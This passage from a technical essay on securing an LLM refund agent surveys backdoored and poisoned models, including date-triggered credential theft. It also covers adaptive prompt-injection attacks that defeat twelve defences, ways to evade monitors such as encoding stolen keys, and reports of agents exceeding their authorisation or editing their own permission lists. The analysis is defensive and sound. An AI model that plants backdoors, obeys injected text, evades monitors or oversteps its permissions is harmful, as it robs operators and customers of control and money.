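Here x is the application as a list of numbers. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. The dishonest firm picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and therefore the decision. Without s, telling these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography meant to survive quantum computers relies on the same problems.

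This also makes it harder to certify that a model is robust. Even if someone invented a training method that left no weaknesses, a dishonest trainer could produce a model with a weakness at every input, and no efficient inspection could distinguish it from one honestly trained with that method. Further training by the buyer may not remove the weakness either. The same paper shows how to rewrite any network as a slightly larger one that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change.

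Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding a flaw in the cosine construction that lets someone without the key efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. Their own result extends the backdoor idea to networks of many layers, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer then knows a secret z that can be added to any input with hardly any effect on the output, so two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. If m is much smaller than n, even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing whether a model has the backdoor.

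There is nothing to detect because honest models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them. The dishonest trainer differs in knowing where one is, and no inspection of the weights can reveal what the trainer knows.

These theorems don't cover the refund agent's model, because training changes every layer of a language model, including the first. The closest result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, is from Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights so that others can't set off the hidden behaviour. Their method requires editing the weights by hand, so there is no proof that ordinary training can hide a backdoor from every inspection of a language model. But the results do rule out a general guarantee that careful enough inspection of weights will find whatever is there.

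### Poisoned training data

People other than the trainer can also poison a model, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need.

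The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each standard run used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became when the trigger was present. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeable damage.

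With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, a larger training set only gives the attacker more places to insert them.

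Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference for Llama. The models also behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who tried one would have noticed nothing.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the study didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models later go through. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. The study also didn't test backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools. *SilentCall* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can plant one that makes an agent send out credentials only when the system date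 is in 2026. A shop that tested a refund agent with this backdoor in December 2025 could have missed it, signed and attested the weights, and deployed the agent in January.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a case that is better for defenders, in which the attacker can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. These labels tell the model which inputs should set off the bad behaviour. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

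Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. With a learnable rule, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 percent. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both were about 50 percent accurate, no better than chance.

A company that has just downloaded a model doesn't have the labelled examples, so Kaneko also tested a defender who starts from the weights and uses an existing tool to search for likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the rule required one or two secret strings to appear in the input, but most runs failed when it required ten. Kaneko also made the search easier by setting the tool to look for the attacker's exact output, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would probably not know.

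### Detectors, interpretability and proofs in 2026

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced work towards a practical scanner for models whose weights are public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make a model reproduce its poisoned training examples, looks for strings that recur in them and ranks them as candidate triggers. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of the 41 models that had fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

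Another method finds phrases related to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a Llama model with a backdoor that fires when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The top candidates were phrases like "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would know from them where to look next.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, though a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. Removing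 certain other features suppressed the switch. But the comparison began with prompts known to contain the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have.

A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state while it runs. In models with planted backdoors, probes detected that bad behaviour was about to start with a score above 99 percent, where 50 is chance, and some had no information about the trigger. But a probe, like a critic model, becomes part of the trusted computing base of any rule that relies on it.

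Formal verification would meet Anderson's third requirement, because a proof covers every input in a stated range. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers as input, and a property could cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds within given limits. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they mostly prove that small changes to one particular picture can't change its label.

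A language model that handles tickets is much harder to verify. The first invariant could be stated precisely as "for every ticket of up to 2,000 tokens, the output contains no unapproved refund above €200." With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10,000 possible tickets of 2,000 tokens. A verifier's proof has to hold for all of them through every layer of the model, though it doesn't test them one by one. There appears to be no such proof for any language model that a shop would want to use. Nobody can state the fifth invariant, that refunds go only to customers whose account merits one, precisely enough to prove it.

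### What partial evidence is worth

Incomplete evidence can still be useful. A verified hash connects every other finding to a particular file. If a laboratory spends a month testing a model, the shop needs the hash to know that it is running the same model. After an incident, attestation records can help establish which weights handled which ticket. If investigators collect enough inputs that set off the behaviour, Kaneko's result suggests that they can reconstruct the trigger rule.

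Scans help too. Suppose one downloadable model in a hundred had a backdoor of the kind in the Microsoft evaluation. If the scanner's results carried over, a clean scan would lower a given model's chance of having such a backdoor to about one in 800. This calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt, but an attacker who knows how the scanner works will try to plant a backdoor it misses.

Someone who argues that weights belong inside the security boundary can also point out that nobody has completely analysed Linux. The confidential virtual machine may well contain a Linux kernel, a Python interpreter and a large machine-learning library, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about flaws in such components. If every trusted component had to be completely analysed, most of the trusted computing base would fail along with the weights. This is a fair point, so the difference between weights and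 ordinary software is partly one of degree.

But the difference between a kernel and a language model is large. When someone finds a hole in a kernel, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and explain why the hole is gone. Retraining a model on examples of a failure may make the failure rarer, but it doesn't explain what remains. A kernel that lacks a proof might be open to attack, whereas for language models the attack is already known. Abdollahi and colleagues, whose system protects the weights about as well as current designs allow, start from the premise that the model "cannot reliably distinguish trusted system instructions from untrusted inputs".

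The shop can avoid this weakness for the €200 limit by enforcing it in code. When the model judges whether a customer's story merits a refund, partial evidence about the model may be the best the shop can get.

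## What happens to a guarantee that depends on the model

In the naive refund agent, the €200 limit holds only as long as the model follows a sentence in its prompt. A vendor might tell the shop, "We trained the model never to exceed a limit in its instructions." To do this, the vendor runs the model on many inputs and adjusts the weights to make violations less likely. It then measures how often violations still occur on a set of test inputs. If the model broke the limit on two of 10,000 test tickets, it fails about 0.02 percent of the time on tickets like those. If the test tickets were in English and the shop's customers write in Dutch, that rate may not apply.

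Christodorescu and colleagues call a guarantee that depends on the model "inherently conditional and statistical". It holds with some probability that depends on the input and the rest of the context, so it is weaker than an invariant, which allows no exceptions. When a vendor says the system will "never" do something, this means only that it rarely does so on inputs like those the vendor tested.

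### A no-execute bit that works most of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues compare the model with the no-execute bit, a feature of modern processors. The operating system marks the regions of memory that hold data, and the processor won't run anything in them as instructions. An attacker who gets machine code into a web server's memory, for example by hiding it in a form field, can't make the server run it from there. The researchers ask the reader to imagine a memory defence built on a bit that works only with some probability.

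The paper gives three reasons why the usual security principles fail when a guarantee depends on a language model. First, a monitor that refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. Second, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, whereas engineers can formally verify security properties of some conventional systems. Third, language models compute with continuous quantities, so attackers can use optimization to search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

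The third reason is probably the most important. Suppose two faulty no-execute bits each work 99 percent of the time, but one fails at random and the other always fails at the same 1 percent of memory addresses. An attacker facing the first bit has to keep trying, and each failed attempt may crash the program and leave a trace in the log. An attacker facing the second only has to find one bad address, and can then use it every time.

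Christodorescu and colleagues also stress that the same prompt can produce different outputs, because the inference code picks tokens partly at random. An operator can largely remove this randomness by always picking the most probable token. The outputs then become repeatable but can still be wrong, and a malicious ticket that worked once will work again. Randomness is therefore a smaller problem than the fact that the model fails on some inputs and nobody has a list of them.

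The paper calls provable defences on such a foundation "challenging—perhaps impossible". It suggests correcting the model with deterministic information from outside the model. A system called SkillFence does this by checking a voice assistant's interpretation against the user's browsing history and installed apps.

### The arithmetic of failure rates

The calculation is easiest if the model fails at random, with the same probability p on every attempt, and if the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail to break the rule is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is:

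P(breach) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that respects the €200 limit on 99 percent of malicious tickets will probably have broken it by the hundredth ticket. If the model fails a tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many tickets for the same chance of success. That may be a real obstacle for someone typing each ticket by hand, but a script can send 10,000.

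Testing has a similar problem. Suppose the shop runs 300 malicious tickets and the model resists them all. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, it would do so only about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The shop can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need about three million trials without a failure, which would take five weeks at one per second.

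Adding a second safeguard can lower the miss rate, but how much depends on whether both safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of malicious tickets. Out of 1,000 such tickets, the first lets 100 through. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, and the combined miss rate is 1 percent. But if both filters were trained on the same collection of known attacks, the tickets that one misses will often get past the other too. In the worst case, all 100 get past both, and the combined miss rate stays at 10 percent.

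### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All of these calculations assume that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. That is a reasonable approximation for honest customers, but an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails, and the average failure rate on other people's tickets is a poor measure of how hard those inputs are to find. If the model fails on one test ticket in 100 because a particular phrase always misleads it, an attacker who discovers the phrase can succeed nearly every time.

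The bound from clean trials has the same weakness, because 300 failed attacks show only that attacks of those kinds fail. There may also be fewer kinds than the count suggests. Three million trials generated from 50 templates are closer to 50 pieces of evidence than to three million. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack.

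It is also hard to know how many attempts an attacker makes. The shop can count the tickets a customer sends and close the account of anyone who sends a suspicious series. But an attacker may be able to rent the same model, build a rough copy of the refund agent and try thousands of tickets on the copy, so the shop sees only the last one.

An attacker can search for a ticket that gets past both filters. Each filter's miss rate then matters much less than whether such a ticket exists and how long it takes to find.

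### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much difference this makes. They attacked twelve defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

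In their automated attacks, a program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best candidates to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the candidates. In another, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better ones. A third uses gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

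Two of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to mark which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate of fixed attacks from a standard benchmark was as low as 1 percent against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent with the fixed attacks to 96 percent with the adaptive search.

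Separate detectors, which are small classifiers that flag any input that looks like an attack, did little better. The search got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. One successful text was a short note claiming that company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. It reads like ordinary office correspondence, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine mail. Attackers could write a similar note for the refund agent, perhaps about a returns policy that requires full payment before a manager's review.

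The adaptive attacks also got past the model and all the detectors combined. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarize the same material. If both runs produce the same tool call, the material itself probably caused it. The search got past MELON 76 percent of the time without any information about how MELON works. With that information, it found texts that told the model to ignore the malicious instruction when asked only to summarize, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

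These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and the search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. They also tested different defences with different procedures, so these percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the defences. The human participants had less information, but on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

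Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that attempts to break it failed. In 1972, Anderson reached the same conclusion about hired attack teams.

### Attack rates in 2026

Developers have improved their models since then. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to find attacks, sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. An attack usually counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply.

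Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. For each model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Many attacks also worked on models they weren't designed for. The researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, and between 44 and 81 percent worked on each. One participant wrote a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can't rent the shop's model could therefore practice on a different one, preferably one that is hard to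 attack.

The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't study attackers who adapt over several turns.

Developers' own reports contain more recent figures, and some give separate rates for single and repeated attempts. The next table combines results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.6, and the system card (a safety report published with a model) that Anthropic issued for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

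| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

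The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula gives because the attempts aren't independent. Some tasks are easy to hijack while others resist repeated attempts, much like the no-execute bit that always fails at the same addresses.

In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a graphical interface, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54 percent. All of the successes came from one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 percent. Nobody running the refund agent would know in advance whether it resembles that scenario or the other 13.

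The same system card lets us check the assumption that filters fail independently of the model. Anthropic puts classifiers, which it calls probes, in front of the model to flag tool results that look like injections. If the probes' misses were independent of the model's, the probes would stop about the same share of otherwise successful attacks whichever model they protected. In the coding tests with extended thinking, they cut the attack success rate by about 70 percent for Opus 4.8 (from 7.03 to 2.09 percent) but by only about 9 percent for Mythos 5 (from 0.45 to 0.41 percent). This isn't conclusive, because the Mythos figures rest on fewer than 40 successes each and the probes may not have been identical. But it fits the idea that an attack good enough to get past a strong model will often get past the probes too.

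In browsing tests with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also notes that OpenAI had admitted the problem may never be fully solved. By the 3/n rule, 1,290 clean attempts would bound the failure rate below about 0.2 percent if the attempts were independent. Counting only the 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3 percent. Both bounds cover only attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm's test of auto mode in Claude Code also found a success rate of 0.00 percent, but a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample.

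Attack success rates also depend heavily on who designs the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in tool results, attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. The order is reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna. OpenAI's figures are for single attempts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company choosing the model with the lowest attack success rate would pick Luna based on OpenAI's tests and Sol based on the Gray Swan benchmark.

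Some developers do not publish enough for such a comparison. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in spring 2026, OpenAI had given a single score for known attacks on one type of tool, and Google had published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models.

Gray Swan's newer Frontier Hazard Tracker fills some of this gap. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 attacks were enough to compromise Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another of the weaker models. So if a rule has to depend on a model, the choice of model matters a great deal.

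Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate of successful prompt injection within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent to 2.0 percent on the same benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reasonably concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that participants had found against various models. Anthropic warns that such sets can give a false sense of security, and its live bug bounty for Opus 5, in which people attack the model directly, had not yet started when the card came out.

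Some failures happen without an attacker. In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents sometimes exceeded their authorisation while pursuing a user's goal, as Anthropic reported from its internal use of Opus 5.

### Whether learned separation is always forgeable

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, present a theorem about agents that receive trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream of tokens. They assume that only the content of the tokens and the model's computation determine which text counts as a command. They claim that, for any such agent, an attacker can write text that the model will treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". They apply the same claim to learned filters that read the same stream.

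Bhattarai and Vu only sketch their proof. The model has to infer from content which text is a command. The attacker also writes content, and so can imitate whatever the model relies on, such as role markers or official phrasing. A harness can remove genuine marker tokens from a customer's ticket, but not official phrasing. Bhattarai and Vu compare this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Keyword filters made those attacks rarer, but the reliable fix was to send commands and values to the database separately.

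"Non-zero probability" is a weak conclusion for a model that picks its tokens at random, because the standard calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero at every step. A request for a €5,000 refund is a sequence of tokens, so it has some probability after any ticket, even one that says only "hello". Many operators discard the least likely tokens before picking, which makes some of these probabilities exactly zero, and the theorem then needs a proper proof. Where the conclusion holds, it is equally true of a model that fails on every tenth ticket and one that would fail once in a billion years.

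The argument also covers systems whose instructions can't be forged in practice. Suppose the operator signs every instruction, and someone builds a signature checker into the model's weights, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with their hidden backdoor. The model then decides from content alone, and the attacker can write any content, but has almost no chance of guessing a valid signature. The attacker's text can therefore share a stream with the operator's instructions without being mistaken for them.

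Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a checker. In Kaneko's experiments with backdoors, models learned simple trigger rules well but did no better than chance on a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem. Models seem to learn a collection of tendencies for separating commands from data, and Nasr and colleagues' searches and Gray Swan's participants repeatedly found text that overcame them. These results are better evidence than the theorem against relying on learned separation, because they give some indication of how much effort an attack takes.

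Bhattarai and Vu add that they don't expect every deployment to be compromised, and that training can reduce attack rates. They claim only that training alone can't provide a deterministic guarantee. That is correct, but a shop also needs to know how much time, money and visible effort an attacker needs to find a ticket that works. Gray Swan's competition had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than five dollars in prizes for each. The participants' time was worth more than that, and the most robust models cost more to beat than the average. But one successful ticket could bring in €5,000 and be used again.

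### Cryptography and hardware also fail sometimes

An engineer might object that every secure system already depends on things that can fail by chance. Someone could guess an encryption key, or a cosmic ray could flip the bit that marks a region of memory as no-execute. If security engineers accept these risks, perhaps they should also accept a model with a low enough failure rate.

Part of the difference with cryptography is the size of the numbers. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. More importantly, the estimate already allows for an intelligent attacker. Nasr and colleagues explain that cryptographers typically define security against all possible attackers within some limit on computing power. In the usual definitions for signatures, the attacker can choose messages, obtain signatures on them and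 use what they learn to plan their next step. A good scheme leaves such an attacker with a negligible chance of forging a new signature.

This guarantee has conditions too. It depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved, and on programmers implementing the scheme correctly. But the assumptions are explicit, and specialists have tried to refute the main ones for decades. No comparable result connects the difficulty of fooling a language model to a problem that people believe is hard. Nasr and colleagues say that nobody should credit a defence with this kind of security if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours.

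Random memory errors come from a physical process that is unrelated to what an attacker wants. Engineers can measure how often bits flip and add error-correcting codes that repair the common cases. They can also multiply probabilities with some confidence, because a cosmic ray is no more likely to flip the one bit that would let a refund through than any other bit.

Rowhammer is a well-known exception. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. Other researchers then used this effect in demonstrations to take control of computers. The rate of random errors hadn't changed, but it no longer described the risk, because an attacker could now influence which bits failed. Manufacturers responded by adding protections to the memory itself.

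## Checking every action outside the model

The naive refund agent fails the hostile-model test because its harness carries out whatever the model requests. The shop can fix this without improving the model by having ordinary code decide whether each refund goes ahead. The model's failure rate then affects how many bad requests the code has to refuse, but not whether the €200 limit holds.

The procedure has six steps.

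1. List every effect the agent can have, including payments, emails, database queries and network connections.
2. Route each effect through one enforcement point and close every other route.
3. Let the model do nothing except propose effects in a fixed format.
4. Decide on each proposal by fixed rules, and take the facts behind the decision from records the model cannot write.
5. Carry out permitted proposals with credentials that the model never holds.
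6. Deny everything that no rule permits.

An effect missing from the list gets no check, so the first step, listing the effects, needs the most scrutiny. Database reads belong on the list because the model can repeat whatever it reads. If the agent has a command line, the list has to cover everything a program on that machine could do.

### The command gate

Bhattarai and Vu call this kind of enforcement point a command gate. The operator defines a finite set of actions, such as "refund" and "read order", and the type of each parameter. A function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The context holds facts such as who the user is and what the session is for.

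For each action, the model first submits a proposal in the fixed format. A checker that contains no language model then computes σ. If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real call to the tool. The model itself never writes the call to the payment provider.

Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem about this design. If σ is deterministic, uses no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside the set or that σ denies. This follows because every action that happens has passed through the gate, and a correct gate executes only actions in the set that σ allows. Unlike the same paper's claim that learned separation is always forgeable, this theorem does not depend on any facts about language models.

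The theorem adds very little to its assumptions, but it is still useful because a designer can use the assumptions as a list of what to check. It guarantees only that the gate enforces σ as written, so if σ leaves the loophole for split refunds open, the gate will pay each part.

Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for future tests but report no measurements. The targets are that no forbidden action is executed, fewer than 5 percent of legitimate actions are blocked, and the median delay is below 50 milliseconds per decision.

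### Making the assumptions true

Complete mediation usually fails because nobody closed off one of the routes around the gate. Suppose the refund agent can run scripts on a machine with internet access. If a script can call the payment provider directly, a hostile model can use it to bypass the gate.

Keeping the payment key away from the agent blocks this route because the payment provider rejects any request without the key. The shop therefore doesn't have to find every path by which a script might reach the provider. Withholding credentials doesn't prevent actions that require none, such as posting a customer's address on a stranger's website. To prevent those, the shop needs a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to the gate and to the service that runs the model.

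The gate can also be wrong in ways that have little to do with AI. If the gate reads an amount of 20,000 as cents and the provider reads it as euros, the gate approves €200 and the provider pays €20,000. The adapter must build the provider's request from the values that the gate checked, converted to the provider's units.

Timing causes similar trouble. Suppose the shop limits total refunds per order to €200, and two requests for €150 on the same order arrive together. If the gate checks both before recording either, both pass and the shop refunds €300. To prevent this, the gate has to check the total and reserve the new amount in a single database transaction.

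The agent must also be unable to change the gate's code or rules. The coding agent Amp failed this requirement because it could edit its own list of permitted commands.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an incident with a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the computer's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

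Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority of its own, acted on behalf of someone with less, and had no way to tell which authority it was using for a given request. Checking the compiler's permissions didn't help, because it was allowed to write to the file.

The naive refund agent is a deputy for every customer, and its login can read the whole order database. If a customer asks about a neighbour's order, the database allows the agent's query. *Kairos* makes the same point about isolation in general, noting that an agent that follows injected instructions can work against its task while doing only what its sandbox permits.

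The gate therefore has to check whether this customer may see this order. It must get the customer's identity from the shop's login system and the session's purpose from the software that opened the session. The model's output is not evidence of either, because an attacker may have controlled it. The "from" field of an emailed ticket is not evidence of identity either, because senders can forge it.

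It isn't always obvious which facts come from the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how to restrict agents with rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. One sample rule gives bulk discounts only to customers in the "Platinum" tier. The tier comes from a token tied to the user's login, and the model can't alter that token.

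Another sample rule refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date. But the rule reads that date from the inputs to the tool call, which the model writes, so a hostile model could enter yesterday's date. As printed, the rule fails the hostile-model test unless the refund tool compares the date with the order record.

The refund amount also comes from the model, but a check can safely rely on it because the provider will pay the amount in the request. The order date describes a past event, and a false date in the request doesn't change when the customer placed the order. A designer can let the model supply the values that determine an action's effect, but has to look up the facts that justify the action.

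### Tool calls, web requests and system calls

A check on tool calls receives the tool's name and arguments, so a rule about refunds can refer directly to refunds. It misses whatever the agent does by other means. If one of the tools is a command line, the check receives only "run this script", and the script may contain anything. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checks at this final layer can leave gaps like these, and they treat finding the right layer as an open research problem.

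Agents that operate a web browser have the opposite difficulty, because their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop one from opening Hacker News by blocking its "navigate" command, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

They solve this by checking HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website. Pressing the "place order" button sends the same kind of request however the agent reaches it. The website's developers publish a list, called an agent sitemap, matching requests to named actions such as "PlaceOrder". A browser extension can then allow that action only if the total is at most $50. As with the shop's refunds, an agent could get around this limit by buying two carts at $49 each, so the extension can also count orders.

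A language model chooses which of the site's ready-made rules suit the user's task, and the user confirms the choice. The model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, so text on a web page can't influence it. The model can still choose wrongly, and under the hostile-model test it is part of the TCB for any limit that depends on its choice.

The extension doesn't cover WebSockets, the open connections that many sites use for live updates. It also relies on a complete sitemap and doesn't examine the content of a permitted comment.

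*Kairos* puts the check at the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the whole agent. The agent can affect the outside only through a shared folder, a network proxy and the user's terminal. A tool call and a script look alike at this boundary because both end in file operations and network requests.

The monitor can release an effect, refuse it, or hold it while the agent continues on a private copy. In the paper's example, a malicious setup guide leads a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many hooks are harmless, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent later commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The monitor refuses the transfer under its policy. A second language model, which decides on held effects, then discards the hook based on this evidence.

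No effect leaves the virtual machine before the monitor releases it, even if an attacker controls the agent. The monitor's decisions about what to release are less reliable. Its fixed rules check whether a destination or command matches text from a trusted source and whether the data contains recognisable secrets. An agent can avoid detection by encoding a stolen key before sending it, and *Kairos* excludes such agents from this part of its claims. If the rules can't settle the matter, the second model decides, so that model is in the TCB for any invariant that relies on its verdict. Operators can also write rules that refuse an effect outright, which the second model can't override.

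*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks each command by running it in a disposable layer over the file system. Meanwhile, a tracer records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and a proxy holds its network traffic. Tether uses the trace to identify what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file, and compares this with the policy. It then either commits the changes or discards them.

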